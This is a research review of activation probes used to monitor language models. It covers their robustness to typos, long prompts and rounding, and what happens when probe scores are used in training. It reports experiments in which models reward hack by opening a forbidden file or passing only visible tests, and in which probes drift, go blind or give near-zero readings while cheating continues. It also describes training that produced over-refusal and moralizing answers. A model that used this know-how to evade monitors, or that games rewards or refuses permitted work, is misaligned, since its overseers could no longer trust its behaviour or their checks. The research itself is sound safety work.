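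When the text contains the evidence, reading it usually works better than probing. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982 for probes that detect harmful replies and 0.995 to 0.996 for text monitors, though the probes take far less compute to run. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest in July 2026, in which the research group reached 0.926 with a method that read only text and 0.945 after adding signals from inside the model. Each of the five linear probes it tested ranked lies below honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Many of the lies in the contest were factual claims that another model could check, which favored the text method.

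### How a probe combines tokens

The rule that turns token scores into one verdict partly determines which words matter. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several such rules, including these four:

| Rule | Score for the whole text | What can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The score at the final token | An edit near the end |
| Mean | The average over all tokens | Long stretches of unrelated text |
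| Maximum | The highest token score | A single misleading word |
| Attention | An average with learned weights | Many irrelevant tokens that each take a little weight |

An attention probe learns two vectors. One, q, sets how much each token counts, and the other, v, sets what the token contributes:

score = Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The best rule for getting one score from a text's many tokens depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that, on company texts, using the last token worked best for environmental topics, while taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics. Guan and colleagues scored replies as a model wrote them. A last-token probe caught 62% of the harmful replies. A probe using a rolling average caught 91%, usually about a seventh of the way through the reply.

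Long prompts are a severe test of these rules. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, made by adding large amounts of code before or after a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
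| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of several learned maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean fails through dilution, as in the Anthropic study described earlier. Attention was supposed to avoid this, but its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose q·h is 8 higher for one telling token than for every other token, which gives it about 3,000 times their weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it gets 75% of the total. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.3%. (The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble to excessive alarms, but its own results show missed attacks and no false alarms.)

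Taking the maximum avoids dilution but lets any single token cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a text of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The windowed probe is a compromise, because several neighboring tokens must score high together but low scores from distant tokens can't dilute theirs. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

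### Ordinary typos

A few typos in a message may change a probe's reading, even though they usually don't change what the message means to the language model. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that, in three models, a typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and leaves its length about the same. Rotating a vector by 50 degrees moves it by about 85% of its length. The effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

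A probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the end of the user's turn, then added about three common typos to each test message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious requests. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A more complex probe at the same token lost just as much, which suggests that the weakness comes from where the probe reads.

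Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point of recall. Spreading typos over every second word changed the ranking:

| Probe | Recall lost, typos near the end | Recall lost, typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
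| Several learned maxima, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Probes that averaged over all tokens did best when one region was damaged and worst when the damage was everywhere. Probes that use attention or a maximum can give damaged tokens less influence. Damage everywhere is an extreme test, though, and the model itself often answered differently, so not all of the change reflects a fault in the probes.

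The researchers also retrained the last-token probe on messages with random typing errors. This reduced its performance loss from 12 points to 3.7 without making it worse on clean text. But anyone designing such training has to guess which errors will occur.

### A readout branched from the model's cache

Since the disturbance fades with distance, a probe could read a token further on. Normally, nothing follows the user's message except the model's answer. David and colleagues got around this by branching from the model's cache. As a model reads, each layer stores vectors, called keys and values, that later tokens use to look back at earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The branched readout works in four steps:

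1. The model reads the user's message as usual and fills its cache.
2. The monitoring software adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, in a separate system block, and the model processes only those tokens, looking back at the message through the cache.
3. The probe scores the activation at the last of the added tokens.
4. The software deletes the added tokens from the cache, and the model answers as though they had never been there.

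The probe now always reads the same token, preceded by the same 30 tokens, so the user's wording can affect the score only through what those tokens draw from the cache. This weakens the effect of surface text on the score. The answer is unchanged because the model never uses the added tokens when it replies. Placing them in a system block instead of the user's message roughly halved the remaining disturbance.

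A probe retrained for the new position had a recall of 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with the typing slips. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for single requests.

The result was weaker on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues also trained the probe with one dataset left out at a time and tested it on that dataset. On the seven datasets that allowed the comparison, the branch raised average recall on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typos then lowered recall by 4.5 points with the branch and 3.5 points without it. The branch therefore improved the probe overall but did not make it less sensitive to typos. With or without the branch, testing on an unfamiliar dataset lowered recall far more than typos did.

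In a related method, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the conversation. They score it once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other. The subtraction cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

### Numerical noise

Identical text doesn't always produce identical activations, because computers round numbers differently depending on the numerical format and how many requests the hardware processes together. This seems to matter very little for a probe trained under one setup and deployed under another. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on three models to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, then compared the results across setups. For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of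 classifications changed.

The results changed when the probes read text that the model had generated. Rounding sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks next, and the text differs from there on. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between setups. The rate was 0.15% where the generated tokens matched at every point Khatri checked, and 12.9% where they didn't.

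The probes were classifying the prompt, which was the same in both runs, so the correct answer could not have changed. In these cases, only 0.11% of verdicts had differed at the end of the prompt, so a few words of the model's own continuation were apparently enough to change a verdict. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 points on average because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The tasks were easy, and Khatri expects more changes for safety probes, which have to work at low false-alarm rates.

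### Accidental errors and deliberate pressure

A probe that withstands typos, long documents and rounding errors can still be easy to defeat. Those changes occur regardless of the probe's score, whereas an attacker or a training process may search for changes that lower it.

The difference between random and targeted changes is large even for a linear probe. Suppose a change of length r is added to an activation with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B. A change in a random direction typically moves the score by r/√4096, or r/64, times the length of the probe's weight vector, while a change directly opposite that vector moves it by the full r times that length. The factor of 64 is only a guide, because real noise isn't perfectly random and an attacker who can only edit text can't choose any direction at will. But it explains how a probe can be robust to rounding errors in almost every case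 and still have little protection against a change of the same size aimed at its score.

Kramár and colleagues found the same gap in practice. Replacing plain attention with the windowed version cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, but the share missed among attacks that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards only fell from 43.4% to 42.5%.

The branched readout shields the probe from the last few words a user types. But the added tokens still pass through the same layers as the answer, so here too training pressure can affect the probe through the shared weights.

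## Blocking gradients through the monitor and scoring on a frozen copy

When developers use a probe's score in training, training can change the weights that produce the activations, and the probe may stop working even on unchanged text. To try to prevent this, developers can detach the score, so that no gradient flows through it, or compute it on a frozen copy of the model. These two precautions are easy to confuse, but a short calculation shows how they differ.

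### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a model answers a prompt with the text y with probability π(y), and a probe gives that text a cost c(y). The average cost is

J = Σ π(y) c(y)

Training lowers J by following its gradient with respect to the model's weights. If the probe reads the model's own activations, both π(y) and c(y) depend on those weights, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ c(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇c(y)

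The first term changes how often the model writes each text. The second changes the penalty on a fixed text by moving the activations that the probe reads. Fel and colleagues derive the same split for a penalty summed over the tokens of an answer.

For example, suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time and a safe one otherwise, and the probe assigns a penalty of 3 to the harmful answer and 1 to the safe one. The average penalty is 2. Training can reduce it to 1.2 by making the harmful answer less likely, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. It can also reach 1.2 while the model still gives the harmful answer half the time, by shifting the activations until that answer's penalty is only 1.4, since 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

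Detaching the score removes the second term, so the gradient only pushes the model to make heavily penalized texts less likely. But the next round of scoring uses the updated weights, so the penalty for a given text can still drift. A frozen copy prevents that too, because its weights never change.

| Where the training score comes from | Does training directly push down the score of a fixed text? | Can that score drift during training? |
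|---|---|---|
| Trained model, attached | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model, detached | No | Yes |
| Frozen reader | No | No |

The table describes only the score used in training. A probe that later monitors the finished model reads that model's own activations, which training has changed. Scoring on a frozen copy keeps the training signal consistent, but only an experiment can show whether the original probe still works on the trained model.

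The second term also carries much more information than the first. It gives the effect of each weight on the score, whereas the first provides only one number per sampled answer, or at most one per token. An attached score is therefore likely to change what the probe reads much faster than a detached one.

### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues compared the three arrangements on a task that rewards cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model read the numbers from one file. The target was in a second file, which the prompt told the model not to open. The prompt also gave a range that contained the target.

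A correct solution earned a reward of 1 on the first try, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth. A failure earned nothing. The model could get the full reward by opening the forbidden file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The second method broke no rule, and the researchers counted it as honest.

They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. They ran each method with three random seeds. Each run had 150 updates, with 512 attempts per update in groups of 32.

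To penalize cheating, they needed a direction for it in the activations. They used either a logistic probe, trained at the points where the model began an allowed or a forbidden action, or a difference of means from synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks. An attempt's score was the highest value along this direction at any of its tokens in layer 19. They measured how many standard deviations this score lay from the average of its group, and subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward. An attempt 1.5 standard deviations above average would thus lose 0.6, more than half of the largest possible reward. (The penalty shrank in groups whose rewards hardly differed.)

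They computed the score in three ways:

1. on the model in training, with the score detached
2. on the model in training, with the score attached
3. on a frozen reader that processed the finished attempts separately

The frozen reader in this experiment was a different and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own direction for cheating, so any advantage it showed could come from its size as well as from being frozen.

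Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. All three ways of scoring nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 96% to 98% by the end of training.

Fel and colleagues also tried discarding every attempt that had opened the file, but this worked in only one of three seeds, even though they knew exactly which attempts had cheated. Discarding an attempt has no effect on the model, so it doesn't make that attempt less likely, as a penalty would.

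The improvement carried over to a task the models had not trained on. In 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move, the original model opened the file 30% of the time and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file 99% of the time. After training with any of the probe penalties, it did so at most 0.4% of the time. The models scored on their own activations solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly, and those scored by the frozen reader solved 71% honestly.

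### What the original probe could still read

The three methods prevented cheating in Countdown about equally well but affected the monitor differently. Every ten updates, the researchers ran a fixed set of attempts that the model had written before training through the current weights and applied the original probe. Since the text never changed, any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in the activations.

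The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.98 before training. With the attached score, it fell to 0.57 by update 150, close to chance. With the other methods, it ended between 0.87 and 0.90. New linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every trained model, so cheating and honest attempts were still easy to tell apart.

The average error rate still rose from 2% to between 10% and 13% when the score was detached or the reader was frozen. That increase would matter a great deal for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. Balanced accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, and refitting the probe changes both its threshold and its direction. Part of the lost accuracy, including in the attached runs, might therefore come from a threshold that no longer fits.

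The attached model had also stopped cheating, so at that point there was almost no cheating for its failing probe to miss. The harm would come later if more training or an unusual prompt brought the cheating back while developers still relied on the old probe. In this experiment, an attached score did no lasting damage for a developer who plans to refit the probe and has the labeled examples needed.

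### Training against harmful answers

In Countdown, solving the puzzle earned the reward and the probe only adjusted it. Fel and colleagues then trained models on harmful requests, with the probe's score as the only reward. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. A second term in the objective discouraged the models from departing too far from their original behavior.

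Some runs used the attached loss from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For a token with probe score z, this loss is max(0, 1 + z), so a token costs nothing once its score is −1 or lower. Other runs used the score as a detached reward. In these, each token was responsible for its own harm score and for those of the tokens after it, with later tokens counting less:

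G = z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + …

The discount γ determines how far ahead this sum effectively reaches, which is about 10 tokens at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. Short horizons worked better. Across the settings tried, the typical harm score after training was 0.02 to 0.07 with horizons of 1 to 10 tokens, and 0.09 to 0.19 with a horizon of 100. With a long horizon, the opening words of an answer are penalized for harm in everything that follows.

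Here the frozen reader was a copy of the model made before training. The table compares this reader with the attached loss on harm, which a separate language model rated from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Attached probe | Detached, frozen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, Mistral | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Harm score, Llama | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Safe prompts answered, Mistral | 98% | 98% | 80% |
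| Safe prompts answered, Llama | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| New safe prompts answered, Mistral | 91% | 91% | 67% |
| New safe prompts answered, Llama | 89% | 86% | 81% |

The frozen reader reduced harm more than the attached probe did, but models trained with it refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for the probe. Fel and colleagues selected the least harmful version of each model that kept 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of safe prompts. The Mistral model trained with the frozen reader answered 80%, the lowest rate the rule allowed, and it refused about a third of the safe prompts not used for selection.

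Part of the frozen reader's success came from the direction it used, which in the runs above was a difference of means. When the researchers instead put a linear probe or a more complex detector on the same frozen copy, the models had harm scores of 0.31 to 0.44 in a test where the reply already began with words of agreement, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for the difference of means. As with the bird photographs, the direction that best detects a concept was not the best one to train on.

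### Isolating the direct gradient

Fel and colleagues tested the original probe on 1,000 held-out answers after 50 updates with each method. When gradients flowed through the training probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. Refitting the training probe after every update did not prevent this. When they used the same probe as a detached reward, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. After the runs in which gradients flowed through the probe, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect harmfulness, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

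The share of pairs that the probe put in the wrong order rose from 13% to about 39% in the attached runs, but by only one to three percentage points with the detached reward.

This comparison changes the learning algorithm as well as the gradient path, so the researchers added a control. They started with a loss that used a frozen reader and affected the model only through its token probabilities, then added the attached penalty from the original probe. On Mistral, that probe's AUROC was 0.67 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. On Llama, it was 0.74 with the penalty and 0.84 without it. Adding the penalty also increased the total pressure on the model, so the control isn't conclusive on its own. Together with the detached runs, it is good evidence that the direct gradient causes most of the drop in the probe's AUROC.

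Although the training probe read layer 19, original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, because the gradient passes back through all the earlier layers. Keeping an old probe at another of these layers would therefore not have helped. After 400 attached updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

The concept's movement alone doesn't explain the failure either. On Mistral, the difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated by up to 62 degrees under the attached loss. It rotated by about 50 degrees with the frozen reader, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 there. A probe can still work after a large change in how the activations represent a concept, as long as its weighted sum still separates the two groups.

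Each setting in the harmlessness experiment used only one seed, so a difference of 0.02 between two methods means little. The gap of more than 0.2 between attached and detached scores is more convincing, because it appeared on both models and a similar gap appeared in Countdown with three seeds. Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, also has a commercial interest in showing that developers can safely train on a model's internals. They report the failures and the extra refusals, but independent replication would be more useful than another experiment from the same group.

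### Detached scores can still drift

A study from outside Goodfire found that detaching gave less protection. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. The probe read the model's current activations, and its score affected training only as a penalty on the reward. Over ten seeds, the probe's score for the same text still fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37).

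The calculation above shows that a detached score never directly trains the model to lower the score of a fixed text, but it covers only a single update. An update that makes a low-scoring answer more likely also strengthens the internal computations that produced it, and the model may use the same computations to read other texts. Over hundreds of updates, these side effects could add up in one direction. This is a possible explanation that the experiment did not test.

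Several differences between the two groups' experiments might explain the results. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps, compared with 150 and 50 updates in Fel and colleagues' experiments. Their probe was more complex and was trained on data from other tasks, and most of their runs ended in cheating, whereas the Countdown penalties stopped it almost at once. A penalty has less to act on when the cheating stops early. That can't fully explain the results, though, because a probe trained on examples of the same cheating suppressed it well and still drifted by 0.32 in new runs.

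Across the settings tested, penalties that made up a larger share of the reward prevented cheating better but were also associated with more drift. A weak penalty protects the monitor largely because it has little effect on the model. The link to drift was fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.24 between a penalty's share of the reward and the change in the probe's score.

Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. The model then learns from a slightly different set of examples, with no signal about which answers scored high. This eliminated the drift in the probe's scores, but the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Similarly, filtering failed in two of three seeds in Countdown. Dropping flagged answers seems to affect the monitor less than penalizing them does, but it also seems less reliable at changing behavior.

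Wong and colleagues point out that many earlier studies of probes in training computed their scores on a frozen copy. Evidence from those studies therefore doesn't automatically apply to a detached score on the current model. A practical disadvantage of a frozen copy is that it has to process every answer again during training.

### Pressure on the text

When the reader is frozen, training can't lower the score of a given text. It can still lower the average score by changing which texts the model writes, and a text that scores low for harm isn't necessarily a good answer.

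Fel and colleagues saw this when they continued the harmlessness runs to 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The harm score remained at 0.01, and the original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on the trained models. The training looked successful by both measures, but the answers to harmful prompts had grown to the maximum length of 256 tokens and consisted of moralizing speeches or strings of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, the Mistral model replied in part, "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities." The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts.

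The reader was probably correct to score these answers as harmless, but the reward consisted only of that score, which measured one property of an answer. In Countdown, a model that produced empty moralizing would have earned no reward, because it would not have solved the puzzle. A frozen reader is therefore safer as a correction to a reward that already measures usefulness than as the entire reward. Fel and colleagues suggest limiting length or how far the model may move from its original behavior.

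The attached runs did no better over the same period. Their text also broke down into repeated fragments, and the original monitor stopped working on them too. Freezing the reader removed one of the two problems.

Even the original probe's good result may depend on when training stops. In the long runs with a frozen reader, probes in Mistral's last layers lost more accuracy than the one at layer 19, and Fel and colleagues warn that longer training can degrade the original probe although the reader never changes. They leave open what happens in the largest models and training runs.

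### Features as rewards

In an earlier Goodfire study, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen reader to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims. Checking such claims normally requires a strong language model with web search, which is too expensive to run on every answer in training. They instead ran those checks once, trained probes on the results, and used the probes to supply the reward.

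The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model has to decide whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short passage that does so.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads that passage. One probe on its activations scores retractions, and another scores corrections.
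4. The original model also judges whether the passage is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these ratings and the probe's score.

Multiplying the ratings protects the quality of the text, because a passage that scores well on the probe but is unreadable or off topic gets a reward near zero. The long harmlessness runs had no comparable safeguard against moralizing.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 35 came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted into its unfinished answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same alarms and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31%. The 58% reduction is therefore mostly evidence that probes are useful while a model is running, and only partly evidence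 about training on them.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a Gemini model with web search. When choosing the best of 256 attempts at a correction, the probes were also right nearly 15 percentage points more often than the original Gemma model was when asked to grade the passages in words. This accuracy gain is a good reason to use a frozen model's activations rather than its written grades, even though both depend on the same text.

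Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They let the probes choose the best of 32 corrections, using activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The share of successful corrections was practically the same either way. A developer could therefore discard the copy after training and run the probes on the new model. The test used one seed, and the probes only had to rank corrections, so it provides little evidence about whether an alarm threshold set before training would still be right.

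They also checked whether the model had simply made fewer claims, which would lower its error count without making it more accurate. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. An outside language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged.

They conclude that, in this case, learning to be more accurate was easier for the model than evading the probe, but that more optimization might reverse this. The optimization pressure was moderate, since training ran for only 360 steps and changed the model's unaided behavior by 10 percentage points. The result is therefore weaker evidence that frozen readers are safe than if the probes had still worked after a much larger change in the model.

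### A near-zero reading

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured behavior independently of the monitor. Developers who train with a monitor may have only its score, and they might take a low score as proof that training has worked. Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a low score can be misleading.

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs. The model could see one test for each program and earned the reward by passing it. Hidden tests checked whether the program did the job or merely produced the answer that the visible test expected. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Without a monitor, the model cheated on 98.4% of programs by the end of training.

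The experiments used three monitors, which had separated cheating from honest answers in a test before training, with AUROCs of 0.775, 0.751 and 0.732. One was an activation probe. The other two measured how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the most common form of cheating needs hardly any reasoning. They cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer immediately several times, and counted how often it gave the same program as in its final answer. One did this at five points in the reasoning and the other only after the first quarter.

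Both versions ended with a median score of exactly zero in every run. The share of cheating programs was very different:

| Monitor of early commitment | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| One point | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |

The runs within each row differed only in random seed. In three of the six runs, training lowered the score but left most of the cheating in place. The average score was no more informative than the median. For the monitor with one cutoff point, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

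The way training used the score made zero easy to reach. The penalty applied only to answers that scored above their group's average, so it always pushed scores down and set no target score for honest answers. The score was also detached, so no gradient flowed through it. Detaching the score protects the activations from direct pressure, but it doesn't make a low score more trustworthy.

The activation probe failed because it gave practically the same score to everything at the token where it was read in training. That score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step to the last, and between 95% and 97% of programs cheated in all three runs. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program, but in training it read a later token, after an added question about whether the model had been truthful.

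This probe was attached, and its score also counted against the reward, but neither had any effect. The slope of a logistic score p is p(1 − p), so a score of one in a billion has a slope of about one in a billion. The model had no penalty to avoid and almost no gradient to follow. These runs don't test whether attached probes are easy to evade, because this one had never worked.

The study used three seeds per monitor, one model and one task, so it can't show how often bad behavior gets a low score. The researchers also chose weak limits on how far the model could move from its original behavior, a setting in which earlier work had found evasion to be common. But a single pair of runs with the same monitor score and opposite behavior would have been enough to support the claim.

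Zhou and Tao recommend checking behavior with a method the monitor doesn't influence, such as their hidden tests. A broken probe is even easier to find. Running known examples of cheating through each version of the model, as Fel and colleagues do, would have exposed this one at the first step, provided the probe was applied to the same token as in training.

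## How concepts move inside a model and whether refitting the monitor keeps up

When a probe stops working, the concept it used to detect may still be in the model. In experiments with bird photographs, Fel and colleagues found that a probe can fail because training moved the concept to a new direction, removed it from the layer, or left it there in a form that no linear probe can read. Refitting a linear probe repairs the monitor only in the first case.

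### Why a blocked concept comes back

Concepts move partly because using them still improves the model's performance on the task. A two-layer linear model makes this precise. Its input has two features, x₁ and x₂, that both help predict a target y, but x₂ is unwanted. The first layer computes an activation z = Wx. A fixed projection P then removes the direction that encodes x₂, and the second layer computes the prediction ŷ = w·Pz. Training continues with the projection in place.

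Let W₂ be the column of W that encodes x₂, and let δ be the error ŷ − y. With squared error, gradient descent changes that column at the rate

dW₂/dt = −(Pw) E[δx₂]

The vector Pw is the part of the output weights that survives the projection. E[δx₂] is the average of the error times the unwanted feature, and it is far from zero whenever x₂ could supply information that the prediction lacks. So the first layer starts to encode x₂ along a direction that the output already depends on. This happens immediately, even if nothing remains of the old encoding, because W₂ does not appear on the right-hand side.

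For example, suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Before the projection, W is the identity matrix and w = (1, 1), so the prediction is perfect. Blocking the second entry leaves the prediction x₁ and the error δ = −x₂. Then Pw = (1, 0) and E[δx₂] = −1, so a training step of size 0.1 changes W₂ from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The activation after the projection becomes (x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0), and the prediction recovers a tenth of the missing x₂ term.

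A probe that reads the second entry after the projection still gets zero. A new linear probe would detect a faint trace of x₂ in the first entry, and the trace would become clearer with every step. In a simulation by Fel and colleagues, the correlation between the unwanted feature and one coordinate of the remaining activation rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

The unwanted feature now shares the first entry with the useful feature, x₁. A refitted projection that also blocks this entry removes x₁ too. Finding the concept again with a new probe is therefore much easier than removing it again without damage.

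If x₂ did not help predict y, E[δx₂] would be zero and the blocked feature would not return this way. The model also covers the case where developers block a direction outright, which Fel and colleagues treat as the limit of a very strong penalty. An attached probe score can move a concept even when restoring it would not help with the task.

More of the concept returns the longer training lasts. If the useful features partly predict the unwanted one, the model can recover accuracy by relying on them more. Fel and colleagues work out a simplified case with a correlation of 0.95. At one point in training, the model has recovered about 98% of the loss that the projection caused, but only 53% of its former reliance on the unwanted feature. Without correlation, the same recovery requires 86% of the former reliance. In both cases, the model returns to full reliance if trained to convergence, so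 a check early in training can make an intervention look more lasting than it is.

In a multi-layer network, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The push to restore a blocked concept therefore reaches every layer below the block, and any of them can write the concept back. This agrees with the sycophancy experiment, where most of the change was in the layers just below the penalty.

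### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on the bird or the background. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which every landbird appeared over land and every waterbird over water, so a classifier could get every training picture right from the background alone. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

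The researchers found a direction for the background by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and computing the difference of means. They then trained the image model DINOv2 with a penalty on how much its answer relied on that direction, and averaged the results over three seeds. During training they recomputed the penalized direction every 100 steps, but they always tested the monitor with the original one.

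| Setting, with the whole image model free to change | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC of the original background direction |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties at the last layer | 93% to 97.7% | Near 1 for three penalties, near chance for the most accurate ones |
| Penalties at the ninth layer | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1.0 |
| Methods that erase the linear trace at the ninth layer | Lower than with the penalties | Near chance |

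Ordinary training reached only 51.6%, so every penalty at the last layer fixed most of the problem. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the penalties that ruined the monitor.

The three penalties that kept the original direction readable all measured how much the answer changes when the activation moves along the background direction. They were the plain gradient, an average of gradients over slightly perturbed activations, and the change in the answer after adding a random amount of the background direction.

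The penalty used in the sycophancy experiment multiplies the gradient by how far the activation already lies along the direction. Training can also lower this product by shrinking the second factor, which happened here. The average activations for land and water pictures of the same kind of bird became almost identical, and a new nonlinear probe failed along with the original direction, so the concept had disappeared from the layer.

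In a further test, Fel and colleagues traced the cause by varying how much gradient could flow through the second factor. With little or none, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Past a critical amount, readability collapsed, and it collapsed sooner under heavier penalties. Blocking that gradient prevents this loss of readability, for much the same reason that detaching a probe's score protects the activations it reads.

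When the researchers stopped updating the penalized direction, the concept moved to a new one. Accuracy still rose, but the current difference of means drifted away from the penalized direction. When they updated it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the answer's dependence on the background dropped at each update and grew back before the next. Updating works if it is faster than the concept's movement, whose speed depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would help with the task.

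### Equal averages, different products

The erasure methods at the ninth layer produced the third outcome. One of them, LEACE, changes the activations so that their average is the same with and without the concept. As described earlier, both linear probes scored near chance in this experiment, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98.

A two-variable example shows how that can happen. Let b be 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let c be 1 or −1 depending on the kind of bird. Suppose the layer stores c in its first entry and the product bc in its second.

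| Background b | Bird c | Activation (c, bc) | First entry times second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (water) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 (water) | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| −1 (land) | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 (land) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both water and land, so the difference of means is zero. No other linear probe does better. With weights w₁ and w₂, the two water pictures score w₁ + w₂ and its negative, while the two land pictures score w₁ − w₂ and its negative. (Adding a constant would shift all four scores equally.) Both sets of scores are symmetric around the same value, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. A quadratic probe that multiplies the two entries recovers b without error.

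The two groups have the same average but different covariances. In the water pictures the entries rise and fall together, and in the land pictures they move in opposite directions. Fel and colleagues found the same kind of difference in the image model after LEACE. This finding shows that the information was in how the entries vary together, but it doesn't show that the model used exactly this product.

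Later layers can turn such a code back into a linear one. In the example, |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| equals 2 for every water picture and −2 for every land picture. A layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute this because |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A linear probe on that layer's output would then separate water from land perfectly, which would explain why linear probes worked again two layers later in the image model.

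| What happened to the concept | First monitoring level that reads it again |
|---|---|
| It moved to a new direction | 2, a new linear probe |
| It survived only in products | 3, a new nonlinear probe, or 4, a probe placed after the layers that decode it |
| It disappeared from the layer | None at that layer |

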